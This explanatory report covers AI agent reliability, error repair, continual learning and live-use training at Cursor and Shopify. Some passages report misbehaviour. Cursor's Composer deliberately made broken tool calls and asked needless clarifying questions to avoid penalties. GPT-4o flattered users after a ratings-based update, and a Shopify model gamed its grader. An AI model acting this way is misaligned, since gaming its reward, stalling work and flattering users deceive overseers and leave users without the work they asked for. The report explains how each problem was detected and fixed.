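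Human time is also a rough measure of how many chances an agent has to fail, because an hour of work may involve one hard decision or a hundred easy ones. METR estimates that 80% of its individual human timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and that correcting for such noise could cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%. For some kinds of work, human time barely predicts success, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) leaves such benchmarks out of its main analysis. According to METR (2026), a 12-hour horizon describes how much human labour an agent can replace, not how long it can work alone, and agents usually finish much sooner than a person would.

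### What catching mistakes adds

The calculations so far assume that every mistake is fatal. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction d of its mistakes before they do any harm, its rate of fatal errors falls from e to e(1 − d), and its horizon grows by a factor of 1/(1 − d). At 50% success, an agent with a 1% error rate can complete 69 steps if it repairs nothing, 138 if it repairs half of its mistakes, and 693 if it repairs 90%. Cutting its error rate to 0.1% without any repairs would also let it complete 693 steps.

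In practice, mistakes often take time to do damage. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent with a 3% chance of making a mistake at each step. As long as the mistake remains, each further step has a 5% chance of ruining the task for good. The agent survives 100 steps only about 10% of the time. If it also has a 25% chance per step of repairing the mistake, it survives about 60% of the time. Repair is five times as likely as ruin at each step, so the agent fixes five mistakes in six, and its rate of fatal mistakes drops from 3% to 0.5% per step.

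Those numbers are invented, and the evidence from real agents is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. When an agent did respond to a problem, it usually tried again or changed its plan but kept the false belief that had caused the trouble, and no response fully removed the error.

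These runs can't be used to estimate d, because the study included only failures, and agents that repair their mistakes often succeed. Another limitation is that Claude, not a person, read and classified the runs. Still, the runs suggest that agents could catch many more mistakes just by using information they already have.

Information from outside helps more than asking a model to check itself. When Serval set Qwen3-8B's record count ten too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model recovered within two steps every time. Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their running totals and got mixed results, because the checks used up the context and some models made new arithmetic errors while checking. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also reports that self-correction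 without outside feedback is unreliable and can make answers worse.

The survey also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer mistakes but deeper ones, which they find harder to correct. If so, d could fall along with e, which would cancel some of the benefit. For example, if an agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% but it catches 80% of its mistakes instead of 90%, it makes as many fatal mistakes as before.

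### Could an agent's horizon become infinite?

An agent with an infinite 80% horizon would succeed at least 80% of the time on a task of any length. To see what this would take, add up the hazard from the start of a task to time t and call the total H(t). The success rate is then

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

The agent meets a required success rate s as long as the total hazard H(t) is no more than ln(1/s), which is 0.69 for 50% success, 0.22 for 80% and 0.01 for 99%. Its horizon is infinite only if H(t) never exceeds that limit.

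A constant hazard fails this test because any fixed risk eventually adds up to more than the limit. Catching a fixed share of mistakes doesn't change this, since the rest still add up. The Weibull curve also fails because its total hazard, (t/L)^k, grows without limit whenever k is above 0, even though the hazard itself shrinks towards zero when k is below 1. So Hamilton's falling hazard would not give agents unlimited task lengths, even if Zhao's objection turned out to be wrong.

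An agent's hourly risk of failure has to fall fast enough for its success rate to level off above zero. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first hour, 5% in the second and 2.5% in the third, and keeps halving every hour. The agent's success rate never drops below 81%, so its 80% horizon is infinite, although its 90% horizon is only one hour. If the risk instead falls in inverse proportion to the hours worked, from 10% to 5%, 3.3% and 2.5%, the hourly risks add up without limit. The success rate then drops below 50% after a little over 500 hours and keeps falling toward zero.

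An agent that repairs mistakes faster than it makes them may still be limited in how long a task it can complete. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, the agent is about eight times as likely to repair a mistake at each step as to make one, but it is still certain to fail eventually, because every mistake has some chance of doing permanent damage before it is repaired. If no mistake could do permanent damage, the agent's work would be free of errors at least 89% of the time, however long the task. That assumption is plausible for a draft that the agent can always revise, but much less so for work that involves sending payments or deleting files.

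## How can an agent go on learning after it is deployed?

An agent can keep learning after deployment if its harness saves lessons from its work, or if its developer continues to train its weights. A saved note takes effect immediately and uses almost no resources, but the model has to find it and apply it correctly every time. Training builds the lesson into the model but may damage its other abilities. Researchers disagree about whether notes alone would be enough for an agent to learn a job.

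*Continual Learning Exam* gives a formula in which an agent uses new experience e to update its weights θ, its stored state s, or both. Suppose an agent files invoices for a small company. On 1 March one customer, Harlow, moved from account code 4417 to 5120. The agent keeps using 4417, which it finds on Harlow's earlier invoices, and a bookkeeper corrects it every time. Here, e is the record of the job and her correction. The table shows what various methods would do with e.

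| Method | What changes | What the invoice agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Note or standing instruction | s | A line giving Harlow's new code |
| Skill | s | A written procedure for checking codes before filing |
| Stored case | s | The corrected invoice, as an example to follow |
| New tool or program code | s | A check that rejects out-of-date codes |
| Fine-tuning | θ | A stronger tendency to write 5120 on Harlow's invoices |
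| Training with replay | θ and s | The same tendency, plus a store of old examples for later training |

### Notes, instructions and skills

After the correction, the model writes a note such as "Harlow: use 5120 for invoices dated from 1 March", and the harness saves it. When the next Harlow invoice arrives, the harness searches the notes and copies the most relevant ones into the context. The model then has to recognise that the note applies and write 5120.

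This can go wrong at every stage. The model may not write the note. The search may miss the note if the invoice carries Harlow's legal name, HF Trading. If the note reads only "Harlow's code is now 5120", the agent may misfile a February invoice that arrives late and still belongs under 4417.

How an agent learns after deployment depends largely on who decides what it records. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks agents in five tiers. In the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what an agent stores and when, and in the next, the agent decides. Claude Cowork and Codex, the work agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, are somewhere between these two tiers because their developers designed the system of notes and skills, but the agent can choose what goes into it.

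A harness can avoid the search by loading a file of instructions into the context at the start of every task. The agent then always sees the note about Harlow, but it also sees every other note, and the more notes there are, the easier it is to overlook the relevant one. The AI researcher Daniel Paleka suggests putting all useful feedback into such a file and, when a section gets too long, turning it into a skill, which the agent opens only when a task calls for it. This saves space but brings back the risk that the agent won't open the right skill.

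Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026, *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*) saw this crowding in small models that learned simple games from their own notes. The models won more often as the notes accumulated, then stopped improving, which the team attributes to the context filling up. The notes were limited to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so a leading model with a much longer context could probably use more notes.

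A programmer, or the agent itself, could add a check to the filing tool that rejects 4417 on any Harlow invoice dated after February. This may be the most dependable fix for Harlow because it doesn't rely on the model's reading. But a badly written check could block correct invoices until someone notices.

### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on new examples. Here, the developer would train the model on corrected Harlow invoices until 5120 became its most likely answer. But the same weights also handle every other customer. Let L_new be the model's error on Harlow's invoices and L_old its error on everyone else's. A training step of size η moves the weights in the direction that reduces L_new fastest:

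θ ← θ − η∇L_new(θ)

For a small step, the effect on the old work is approximately

change in L_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

If both kinds of invoice require similar changes to the weights, the product of the two gradients is positive, and training on Harlow's invoices also reduces the error on the others. If they require opposite changes, the product is negative and the error on the others rises. Plain fine-tuning does nothing to prevent this, because it measures only the error on Harlow's invoices. Over many steps, the damage can build up into catastrophic forgetting. The agent might start putting 5120 on other customers' invoices, or get worse at something unrelated, such as reading dates.

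*Continual Learning Exam* traces many of the remedies for deep neural networks to studies from 2016 and 2017. One of them, replay, mixes old examples into the new training. The developer minimises L_new + λL_old, where λ sets how much the loss on old examples counts. A batch might contain ten Harlow corrections and thirty correctly filed invoices from other customers. Replay protects only the abilities that the old examples cover, and somebody has to store those examples. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that avoids this storage by having the model generate practice examples itself.

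Another remedy is to leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on. In the common method known as LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the developer freezes a large grid of weights W, trains two thin grids A and B, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, together they contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Adjusting so few weights limits how much training can disturb old abilities, but also how much the model can learn. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly. While it is loaded, though, it affects every invoice, and later lessons can overwrite earlier ones inside it.

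Self-distillation uses the model as its own teacher. One copy, the teacher, has the note about Harlow in its context. The other copy, the student, answers without the note, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The usual measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(c) ln(p(c)/q(c))

where p(c) is the probability that the student gives to code c, and q(c) is the teacher's. Suppose that on a Harlow invoice the student gives 4417 a 90% chance and 5120 a 10% chance, while the teacher gives them 5% and 95%. The divergence is about 2.4, so training pushes the student hard towards 5120. On another customer's invoice the note should make no difference. The two copies then agree, the divergence is zero, and there is nothing to correct.

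This helps to explain why self-distillation can teach a lesson without much forgetting. Dong and colleagues also found that a student trained on its own answers kept more of its general ability to follow instructions than one trained on the teacher's answers. But the student also picks up the teacher's mistakes. If the note leads the teacher to use 5120 for February invoices, the student will learn to do so too.

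### Pooling lessons from many users

A developer could collect experience from many users and give the improved model back to all of them, as Patel imagines. Dong and colleagues describe a cycle that could do this.

The deployed model first does its ordinary work while the harness saves trajectories, which are full records of what the model did and what happened in response. For the invoice agent, a trajectory would include the invoice, any searches, the code the agent entered and the bookkeeper's reply.

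The developer's server then gives the model one trajectory at a time, along with the lessons the model has written so far, and prompts it to add more. The model receives no scores or correct answers. Dong and colleagues ran this extraction ten times, with different random choices, to get ten sets of lessons.

To train the lessons into the weights, the server takes a second batch of trajectories and cuts each one off at every point where the model had to respond. The student writes the next response without any lessons and learns to match the probabilities of the teacher, a frozen copy of the same model with one set of lessons in its context. The server doesn't need access to the user's systems, because the student writes only one response from each point.

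The developer then sends the updated model back to users, and the cycle begins again with trajectories from a better model. The old lessons no longer take up space in the context, so the model can add new ones.

Pooling lessons across companies works only if they are general enough. "Harlow uses 5120" is useless to other companies, and wrong for one with a different customer called Harlow. "Check the customer's current record instead of copying the last invoice" could help thousands of them. Dong and colleagues therefore told the model to write lessons that would apply beyond the game it had just played, and these lessons helped more than the raw trajectories.

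Their method needs no scores, but it needs informative feedback. In the games, the model got feedback immediately when it hit a wall or fell into a hole. But if the bookkeeper corrects the ledger without telling the model, the trajectory looks like a success, and the model may treat 4417 as correct. Training would then reinforce the mistake and pass it on to the next round. The tests also show little about how well the cycle would work for office tasks, because the two games used grids of only nine and 36 squares and the largest model had about 8 billion weights.

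Fallah and colleagues' CLaaS ("continual learning as a service") updates the model while it works instead of in separate rounds. The harness sends requests to a server as it would to any chat model. The server saves each attempt in a buffer with a reward from a verifier that checks the result. Meanwhile, a training program draws random batches from the buffer, updates a LoRA add-on and loads the new version into the live model.

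CLaaS is built for work that an agent can attempt only once. Some popular reinforcement learning methods have a model try the same problem several times and compare the results, but the invoice agent can't file the same invoice eight times to see which version the bookkeeper accepts. CLaaS uses methods that can learn from a single attempt, and reuses each attempt in several updates to learn more from it.

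The attempts can't stay in the buffer forever, because they came from earlier versions of the model. If an old version gave 5120 a 10% chance and the current one gives it 60%, the old attempt is a poor guide to what the current model would do. CLaaS compares the two probabilities and limits the effect of attempts that no longer match. With one training method, Fallah and colleagues got the best results when they kept attempts for up to 25 updates. Training with that method became unstable at 50 updates, though self-distillation still worked.

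The verifier can also reward the wrong behavior. If it checks only that a code is in use, the agent can get full marks by filing every invoice under "miscellaneous". This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The bookkeeper's correction is more useful than a score because it contains the right code, and the self-distillation version of CLaaS can learn from such text.

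### Are notes and context enough?

Mowshowitz, who had already challenged Patel's pessimism, wrote in February 2026 that skills and context would provide most of what people want from continual learning, and that this would be good enough. He argued that developers release better models every few months, so a company that trains lessons into one model must repeat the work for the next or fall behind. If it keeps the lessons in notes instead, it can usually just give those to the new model.

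Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, changed his mind after using Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3. When he gave Opus a complex project, it looked through his earlier projects and found, for example, that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months before. He pointed out that software engineers learn such things over weeks on the job, and he saw no reason not to call it learning on the job when an agent does the same. In programming, old decisions usually leave a trace in the files, but much of what a good bookkeeper knows was never written down, so an agent couldn't find it by searching past work.

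Patel's *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) calls continual learning "a huge bottleneck". He has since estimated that a person hears or reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, about fifty thousand to a million times as much. The comparison leaves out what people learn from sight, touch and movement, so it probably exaggerates the difference, but the gap is still very large.

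In his December 2025 essay, Patel argues that AI companies' own spending shows that their models can't yet learn on the job. The companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel. He writes that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. That is too stark, because a bookkeeper who trained in accounting before she was hired learns faster on the job. But people don't need to practise with every program they might one day use, and the companies' spending suggests that their models still do.

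Some kinds of knowledge may be hard to supply through context. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that models may never make open-ended scientific progress over long periods without changes to their weights. If a model were trained only on books from a century ago, adding millions of words about modern science to its context would give it plenty of facts, but training it on modern science would probably make it a much better scientist.

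*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) argues that AI needs a different design. In its proposal, System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M decides when to use each. An invoice agent built this way would learn the usual codes by reading the ledger and learn from the bookkeeper's reactions to its filings. It would also notice that it was unsure about the code for Harlow and decide whether to look it up or ask. At present, engineers make such decisions when they choose the data and retrain the model, as *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (The Indian Express) explains.

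They propose to keep System M fixed during an agent's life and improve it over millions of simulated lifetimes, favouring the agents that learn fastest and most robustly. The Indian Express reports that this would need enormous computing power and realistic simulations that run faster than real time. The proposal identifies something that today's agents do poorly, but it doesn't show that a harness couldn't do it too. A standing instruction to look up any code it is unsure of already gives an agent a crude version of System M.

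Greenblatt's reply to Patel, that models fall short of people only in degree, also applies here. He thinks people learn on the job mainly by noticing whether something went well, either from a colleague's reaction or by checking it themselves. For a model to learn this way, its judgement of its own work has to stay accurate even when the model is trained to satisfy that judgement. If the invoice agent wrongly approves some of its own filings, training will teach it to produce more like them.

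Greenblatt added that companies could already update weights during deployment, but that doing so was a lot of trouble for a modest gain. When another commenter asked for evidence that models were learning more from each example, the reply relied mostly on inference and anecdote, because AI companies don't publish such figures.

Which side is right depends on the lesson. Harlow's new code is a single fact, so a note can hold it. The bookkeeper's sense that an invoice looks odd comes from thousands of cases, and she may not be able to write it down. Changing the weights is most useful for learning judgment like this, though it takes far more examples than a note does.

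### Feedback, privacy, cost and testing

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that an agent should never stop learning if its world is too complex to master before release and it still gets a measure of its performance afterwards. Office agents usually meet the first condition, but many don't meet the second. If an agent enters the wrong code in a ledger, the bookkeeper may correct the entry without telling the agent, or nobody may notice the error until the year-end audit.

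Late feedback is a particular problem for training. Some reinforcement learning methods need data from the current version of the model, so each update makes earlier data stale. Behdin and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a programming software company that gathers fresh data and updates its code-suggestion model every 1.5 to 2 hours. A correction that arrives ten months late is of little use to a method like that, but the agent can still use it as a note.

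An agent's own actions also change the data it learns from. If it files fifty invoices under the wrong code, 4417, and nobody corrects them, the ledger contains fifty more errors that the agent may copy.

Privacy is easiest to protect when the agent learns by keeping notes, because each customer's notes can stay in a separate store and the customer can delete them. In Dong and colleagues' cycle, the developer doesn't need access to the customer's systems, but the trajectories still leave the customer's premises, and they can include the names, prices and bank details on invoices. Once training has mixed these details into shared weights, the model might reveal them to another customer, and removing them is difficult. The developer can strip out private details before training, but doing so also removes lessons such as "Harlow uses 5120".

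Giving each customer separate weights would keep the lessons apart but require much more storage. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 10,000 customers would need 160 terabytes. Add-ons with 1% as many weights would need only 1.6 terabytes and could share one copy of the main model. Training is harder to share. Fallah and colleagues' prototype used one high-end processor to run the model and another to train it for a single stream of tasks. The developer would also have to retrain every add-on whenever it replaced the main model.

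Finally, a model that keeps changing is hard to test. Suppose an update lowers an agent's success rate from 99% to 98%, which doubles its failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test, a developer would need to run roughly 2,300 tasks on each version. With an update every two hours, that is about 28,000 test tasks a day. Behdin and colleagues quote the team that built Lyft's self-updating system for matching drivers with riders: "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Lyft ran extensive experiments, switching back and forth between systems, before using the self-updating one everywhere.

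A new note also changes how an agent behaves, and few companies would run thousands of tests each time their agent writes one. But if the note about Harlow causes a problem, the bookkeeper can read it, see that the date is missing and add it herself.

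## What have companies found when they train agents on live use?

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, and Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, train AI agents on records of the agents' work with customers. Cursor has measured small improvements in how users respond. Shopify's clearest result is that a new agent caught up with an older one in two weeks. Neither company has shown that successive updates build on one another. Nearly all this evidence comes from firms describing products they sell.

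### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor first tried live training on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change to the code. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a large record of which suggestions people accept.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user has a chance p of accepting a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is

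0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the gain came from leaving out bad suggestions, which spares programmers many interruptions but doesn't show that Tab learned to write better code.

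### Training Composer on its users

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands at a user's request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that Cursor added training on real sessions because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers.

Cursor's software records how people respond to the current version of Composer and turns their responses into rewards. Suppose a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug in how an app displays dates. The edit probably worked if she keeps it, and probably failed if she writes back that the dates are still wrong. Jackson and colleagues don't publish the reward formula, but part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. They track both kept edits and dissatisfied replies.

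Each round of training uses billions of tokens from these sessions to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs several tests on the new version, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work. If performance hasn't dropped significantly, Cursor releases it to users who let the software choose their model. The cycle takes about five hours, so the feedback stays recent.

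Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. Edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report how long the test ran, how many people took part, how many updates it covered or what the starting rates were. If users had been keeping 80% of edits, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to about 82%. If 10% of replies had been dissatisfied, the new rate would be 9.7%.

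These figures measure how users responded, not how consistently the agent succeeds. A programmer may keep a faulty edit because she hasn't noticed the fault, or complain about a correct one because she dislikes its style. Cursor repeats the tasks in CursorBench, but the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives only average scores and the best result from several attempts, not how often all attempts at a task succeed.

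Testing before release can also miss small drops in success rate. With a new version every five hours, a company would need to run about 11,000 test tasks a day to reliably detect a drop from 99% to 98%.

### How Composer cheated

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Both are cases of reward hacking.

The first exploited a rule about broken tool calls. When Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files, Cursor discarded the example from training. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected score of −0.6 (0.2 − 0.8), while a discarded attempt loses no points. Training made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, so responses that were never penalized, such as broken calls, became more likely. Composer began to make broken calls deliberately on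 tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples. In this example, a broken call would now score −1, so an honest attempt with any chance of success would have a higher expected score.

The second problem was harder to fix because Composer should ask a question when a request is ambiguous. But the reward penalised bad edits, and Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. The reward never discouraged it from asking more questions. Without a change, the share of replies containing an edit would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, though Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

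Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works as intended because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But a programmer who asks Composer for an edit and gets a needless question loses time. The second hack also makes Cursor's results harder to interpret, because an agent that avoids risky edits can raise the share of its edits that users keep while doing less of the work.

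Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will react when it isn't. They write that a higher score means a better model if the reward captures what users want. But both hacks arose because the reward did not capture that, and Cursor discovered the second through its own monitoring.

Users can also reward the wrong behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, with an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it. The company concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that these changes had weakened the main reward signal,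 which had been keeping flattery in check. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users rated it well in A/B tests.

Programming gives some protection against this, because users are unlikely to approve of code that crashes. The protection is weaker for faults that appear months later, such as security holes, because the user may already have approved the edit.

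### Shopify's Sidekick

Shopify's assistant, Sidekick, helps merchants run their shops. One of its agents turns a plain request, such as asking for a warning when stock runs low, into an automated workflow. *Flow generation through natural language* (2026) describes how Shopify replaced the commercial model in this agent with Qwen3-32B, an open model that Shopify trained for this task. There were no past conversations to train on, so Shopify took workflows that merchants had built by hand and used another model to generate requests that could have led to them.

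The new agent matched the old one on Shopify's tests. But when Shopify gave it 1% of real traffic, merchants switched on its workflows at a 35% lower rate than the old agent's. Merchants had asked for things the invented requests didn't cover, such as changing an existing workflow.

Shopify then used a language model to score conversations and sorted the failures by type. Workflows involving email made up 25% of the failures and varied conditions another 16%, so the team added training examples of both. The company reports closing the gap in two weeks. The agent now handles most of the traffic, and Shopify retrains it every week on conversations that scored well and led merchants to switch on the workflow.

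This is good evidence that live use can expose gaps that a company's own tests miss. It is harder to tell how much the agent has improved since then. Shopify found the switch-on rate noisy and began to optimise the judge's score instead, keeping the switch-on rate as a safeguard. It says the judge's scores have risen steadily but doesn't give the figures.

Another Sidekick agent answers merchants' questions by writing queries for Shopify's database. Shopify trains this agent on failed conversations that have been repaired. For example, a merchant might ask which products are almost out of stock, and the agent might include some that have already sold out. The judge gives the conversation a low score. Several leading AI models then criticise the answer, and an arbiter combines their criticisms into one instruction, perhaps to list only products with some stock left. Shopify inserts the instruction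 before the merchant's question and reruns the conversation from there. If the judge approves the new answer, the repaired conversation becomes training material.

A smaller model first learns to imitate the repaired conversations, including their reasoning. It then writes several answers to each question, and reinforcement learning makes answers like those the judge scores highest more likely. Shopify repeats the process daily and mixes old examples with new ones to limit forgetting.

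Shopify says the smaller model now gives better answers than the leading general models but publishes no scores for this comparison. It estimates that a leading model would cost $27 million a year to run at this volume and its own about $1 million, a saving of 96%. In a load test, answers arrived about 38% sooner after Shopify compressed the agent's standing instructions from roughly 6,000 tokens to 1,500. The compression would have helped without any learning from customers, but the cost saving depends partly on training, since the cheaper model had to become good enough to take over.

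People still control what counts as a good answer. Shopify's staff write the scoring rules, and two experts independently grade 25 random conversations. If the experts disagree too often, the staff rewrite the rules. When the automatic repair fails, specialists at Toloka, a company that labels data for AI developers, correct the conversation. Shopify reviews a sample of their work each week and checks fewer labels as long as agreement continues.

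The judge needs this supervision because its mistakes can enter the training data. Toloka reports that changes to one Sidekick judge's instructions alone raised its average accuracy from 75% to 89% in a month, which still leaves about one verdict in nine wrong. The model can also learn to exploit the judge. *How Shopify Built Sidekick*, by theaiengineer, describes a model that learned to game its grader until Shopify made the reward also depend on simple automatic checks.

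### What frontier companies' agents keep

OpenAI uses ordinary conversations to improve its models' weights. It says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that users' ratings help teach its models how to behave. After the failed GPT‑4o update, it promised to put more emphasis on long-term satisfaction. It includes the results of this training in occasional releases, a practice Jain described in 2025 as usual among AI developers.

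The personal agents that arrived in autumn 2026 store much more about each user. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes three of them. OpenAI's Dots retain context across a user's projects, and Meta's Muse saves personal details for later tasks. Google's Gemini has Skills, reusable instructions that it applies when they seem relevant. A harness can store all of these without changing the model.

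Cursor has added learning of this kind to Bugbot, its agent for reviewing code. Bugbot turns developers' reactions into written rules, tests them on new reviews and drops those that get bad responses. By April 2026, customers had switched this on for more than 110,000 code repositories, and Bugbot had written over 44,000 rules. Developers were fixing 78% of its reported bugs before accepting the code, up from 52% in July 2025. But Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, attributes the improvement up to then to Cursor's offline experiments and gives no separate result for the rules.

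### Do the gains compound?

Shopify writes that each training cycle begins with a more capable model, and Cursor claims "compounding gains" in its report on Composer 2. Gains compound if each improvement makes the next one larger or easier to get. A company can release a long series of better versions without compounding gains if each version takes as much new work as the last.

Cursor's live results are too small to suggest rapid compounding. At one update every five hours, Composer would get about 144 updates in 30 days. If each update removed 1% of the remaining dissatisfied replies, about 24% of the original number would be left. The measured fall was 3.13%, about what three such updates would produce. Either the test covered very few updates or most updates changed little.

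Composer's large gains came between versions, and Cursor credits them to training other than live training. On CursorBench, Composer 1 scored 38.0%, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Cursor built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that scored 36.0%, on code and simulated sessions. Composer 2 therefore didn't start from the weights that live training had improved in Composer 1.5. Any lessons from Composer 1.5's users could reach it only through its training data or better-designed rewards. Techzine's *Cursor's advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins* covered Composer 2's release on 20 March 2026, six days before Cursor published the live results for Composer 1.5.

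Composer 2.5 followed in May and started again from the same Kimi model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the model's improvement to new training methods and harder simulated tasks, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and reports no gains from live use.

Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and released in July, comes closer to Patel's idea of pooling experience from many jobs. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some of them records of developers working with agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* doesn't separate the effect of those records from the effect of the rest of the training. It also leaves out the model's CursorBench score, because the training data accidentally included some of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an advantage.

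The results published so far seem to be separate improvements. To test whether gains compound, Cursor or Shopify could keep a copy of the model from before live training and run it alongside each later version on the same fresh customer requests. If the gains compound, each round of training should increase the lead over the old copy by more than the previous round did, for the same amount of data and human work.

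## Do controlled tests show that experience makes agents more reliable?

In controlled tests, agents usually succeed more often once they have some experience of a task or its surroundings, though experience made some agents worse. There is much less evidence that they succeed more consistently. Only one of the main studies reports how often an agent passes every repeated attempt at the same task. In that study, a weaker model given a stronger model's notes could do many more tasks some of the time, but only a few more every time.

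### Meeting the same task again

*Learning on the Job*, released in July 2026, tests agents that keep notes while their weights stay fixed. The agent works for a simulated bank, where it must find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents and make the right changes to a database. It attempts each of 97 tasks four times, trying every task once before repeating any. Another model plays the customer, so the conversation varies between attempts, but the customer's goal stays the same.

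The researchers compared three versions of the agent. The first could search the policies but kept no notes. The other two wrote short rules for later use. After each attempt, the second version was told only whether it had succeeded, while the third was also given the correct sequence of actions if it had failed.

With Mistral Large, an open model, the average success rate on a single attempt was 6.4% without notes, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. The versions did about equally well on their first attempts, and the gains came on later ones. Sonnet 5 with corrections passed 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth.

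Consistency is harder to judge. All three Mistral versions passed 3.1% of tasks on all four attempts, while corrections raised Sonnet 5's rate from 11.5% to 16.5%. But this measure, pass^4, is a poor one for an agent that is still learning. An agent that fails a task once, learns the rule and then passes three times in a row scores the same on that task as an agent that never solves it.

The researchers therefore also report a hold rate, the chance that an agent that has just passed a task passes it again on the next attempt. For Sonnet 5 it was 0.83 with corrections and 0.70 without notes. For Mistral it was 0.88 with verdicts but only 0.65 with corrections, which implies that Mistral failed on the next attempt after about 3 of 26 successes with verdicts and about 15 of 43 with corrections. It may have relapsed more often with corrections because it had taken on many tasks that it could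 not do before and had to find and apply the right rule each time.

A second experiment is a fairer test of consistency. The researchers froze the notes each model had built up from corrections and gave them to the other model. Since the notes no longer changed, the agent started all four attempts at a task with the same knowledge. The last column of the table shows how many tasks the agent passed at least once but not every time.

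| Agent | Passes a single attempt | Passes all four attempts | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no notes | 6.4% | 3.1% | 10 of 97 |
| Mistral Large with Sonnet 5's notes | 28.9% | 9.3% | 42 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no notes | 24.8% | 11.5% | 29 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with Mistral's notes | 31.4% | 16.5% | 30 of 97 |

With Sonnet 5's notes, the number of tasks Mistral passed on every attempt tripled, but the number it passed on some attempts and failed on others quadrupled. Mistral became much more useful, but also much less predictable, because it had previously failed most tasks on every attempt. Sonnet 5 gained about five tasks that it passed every time, and its number of tasks with mixed results barely changed.

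One objection is that the notes simply store answers, since each task came back with the same solution. The researchers reply that the agent still has to recognise which rule applies to a new conversation, and that a different model could use the rules too. But the notes didn't help with other tasks. Late in the first round, the agent already had notes from most of the other tasks, yet its first attempts were no better than the baseline's. The researchers suspect this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule. The results are therefore evidence about recurring work, such as the same customer problem coming back next week.

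The notes did little damage to what the agent could already do. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral sometimes solved without notes, it still solved 11 with verdicts and 10 with corrections, a loss that could be due to chance. The study didn't test abilities outside banking. It also ran each condition only once, with feedback that was never wrong, and its authors work for the company that makes the note-keeping system.

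### Learning from one task to the next

An employee also learns things on one task that help with a different one. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do the same, using sequences of related tasks in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share it leaves unused. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries on later questions.

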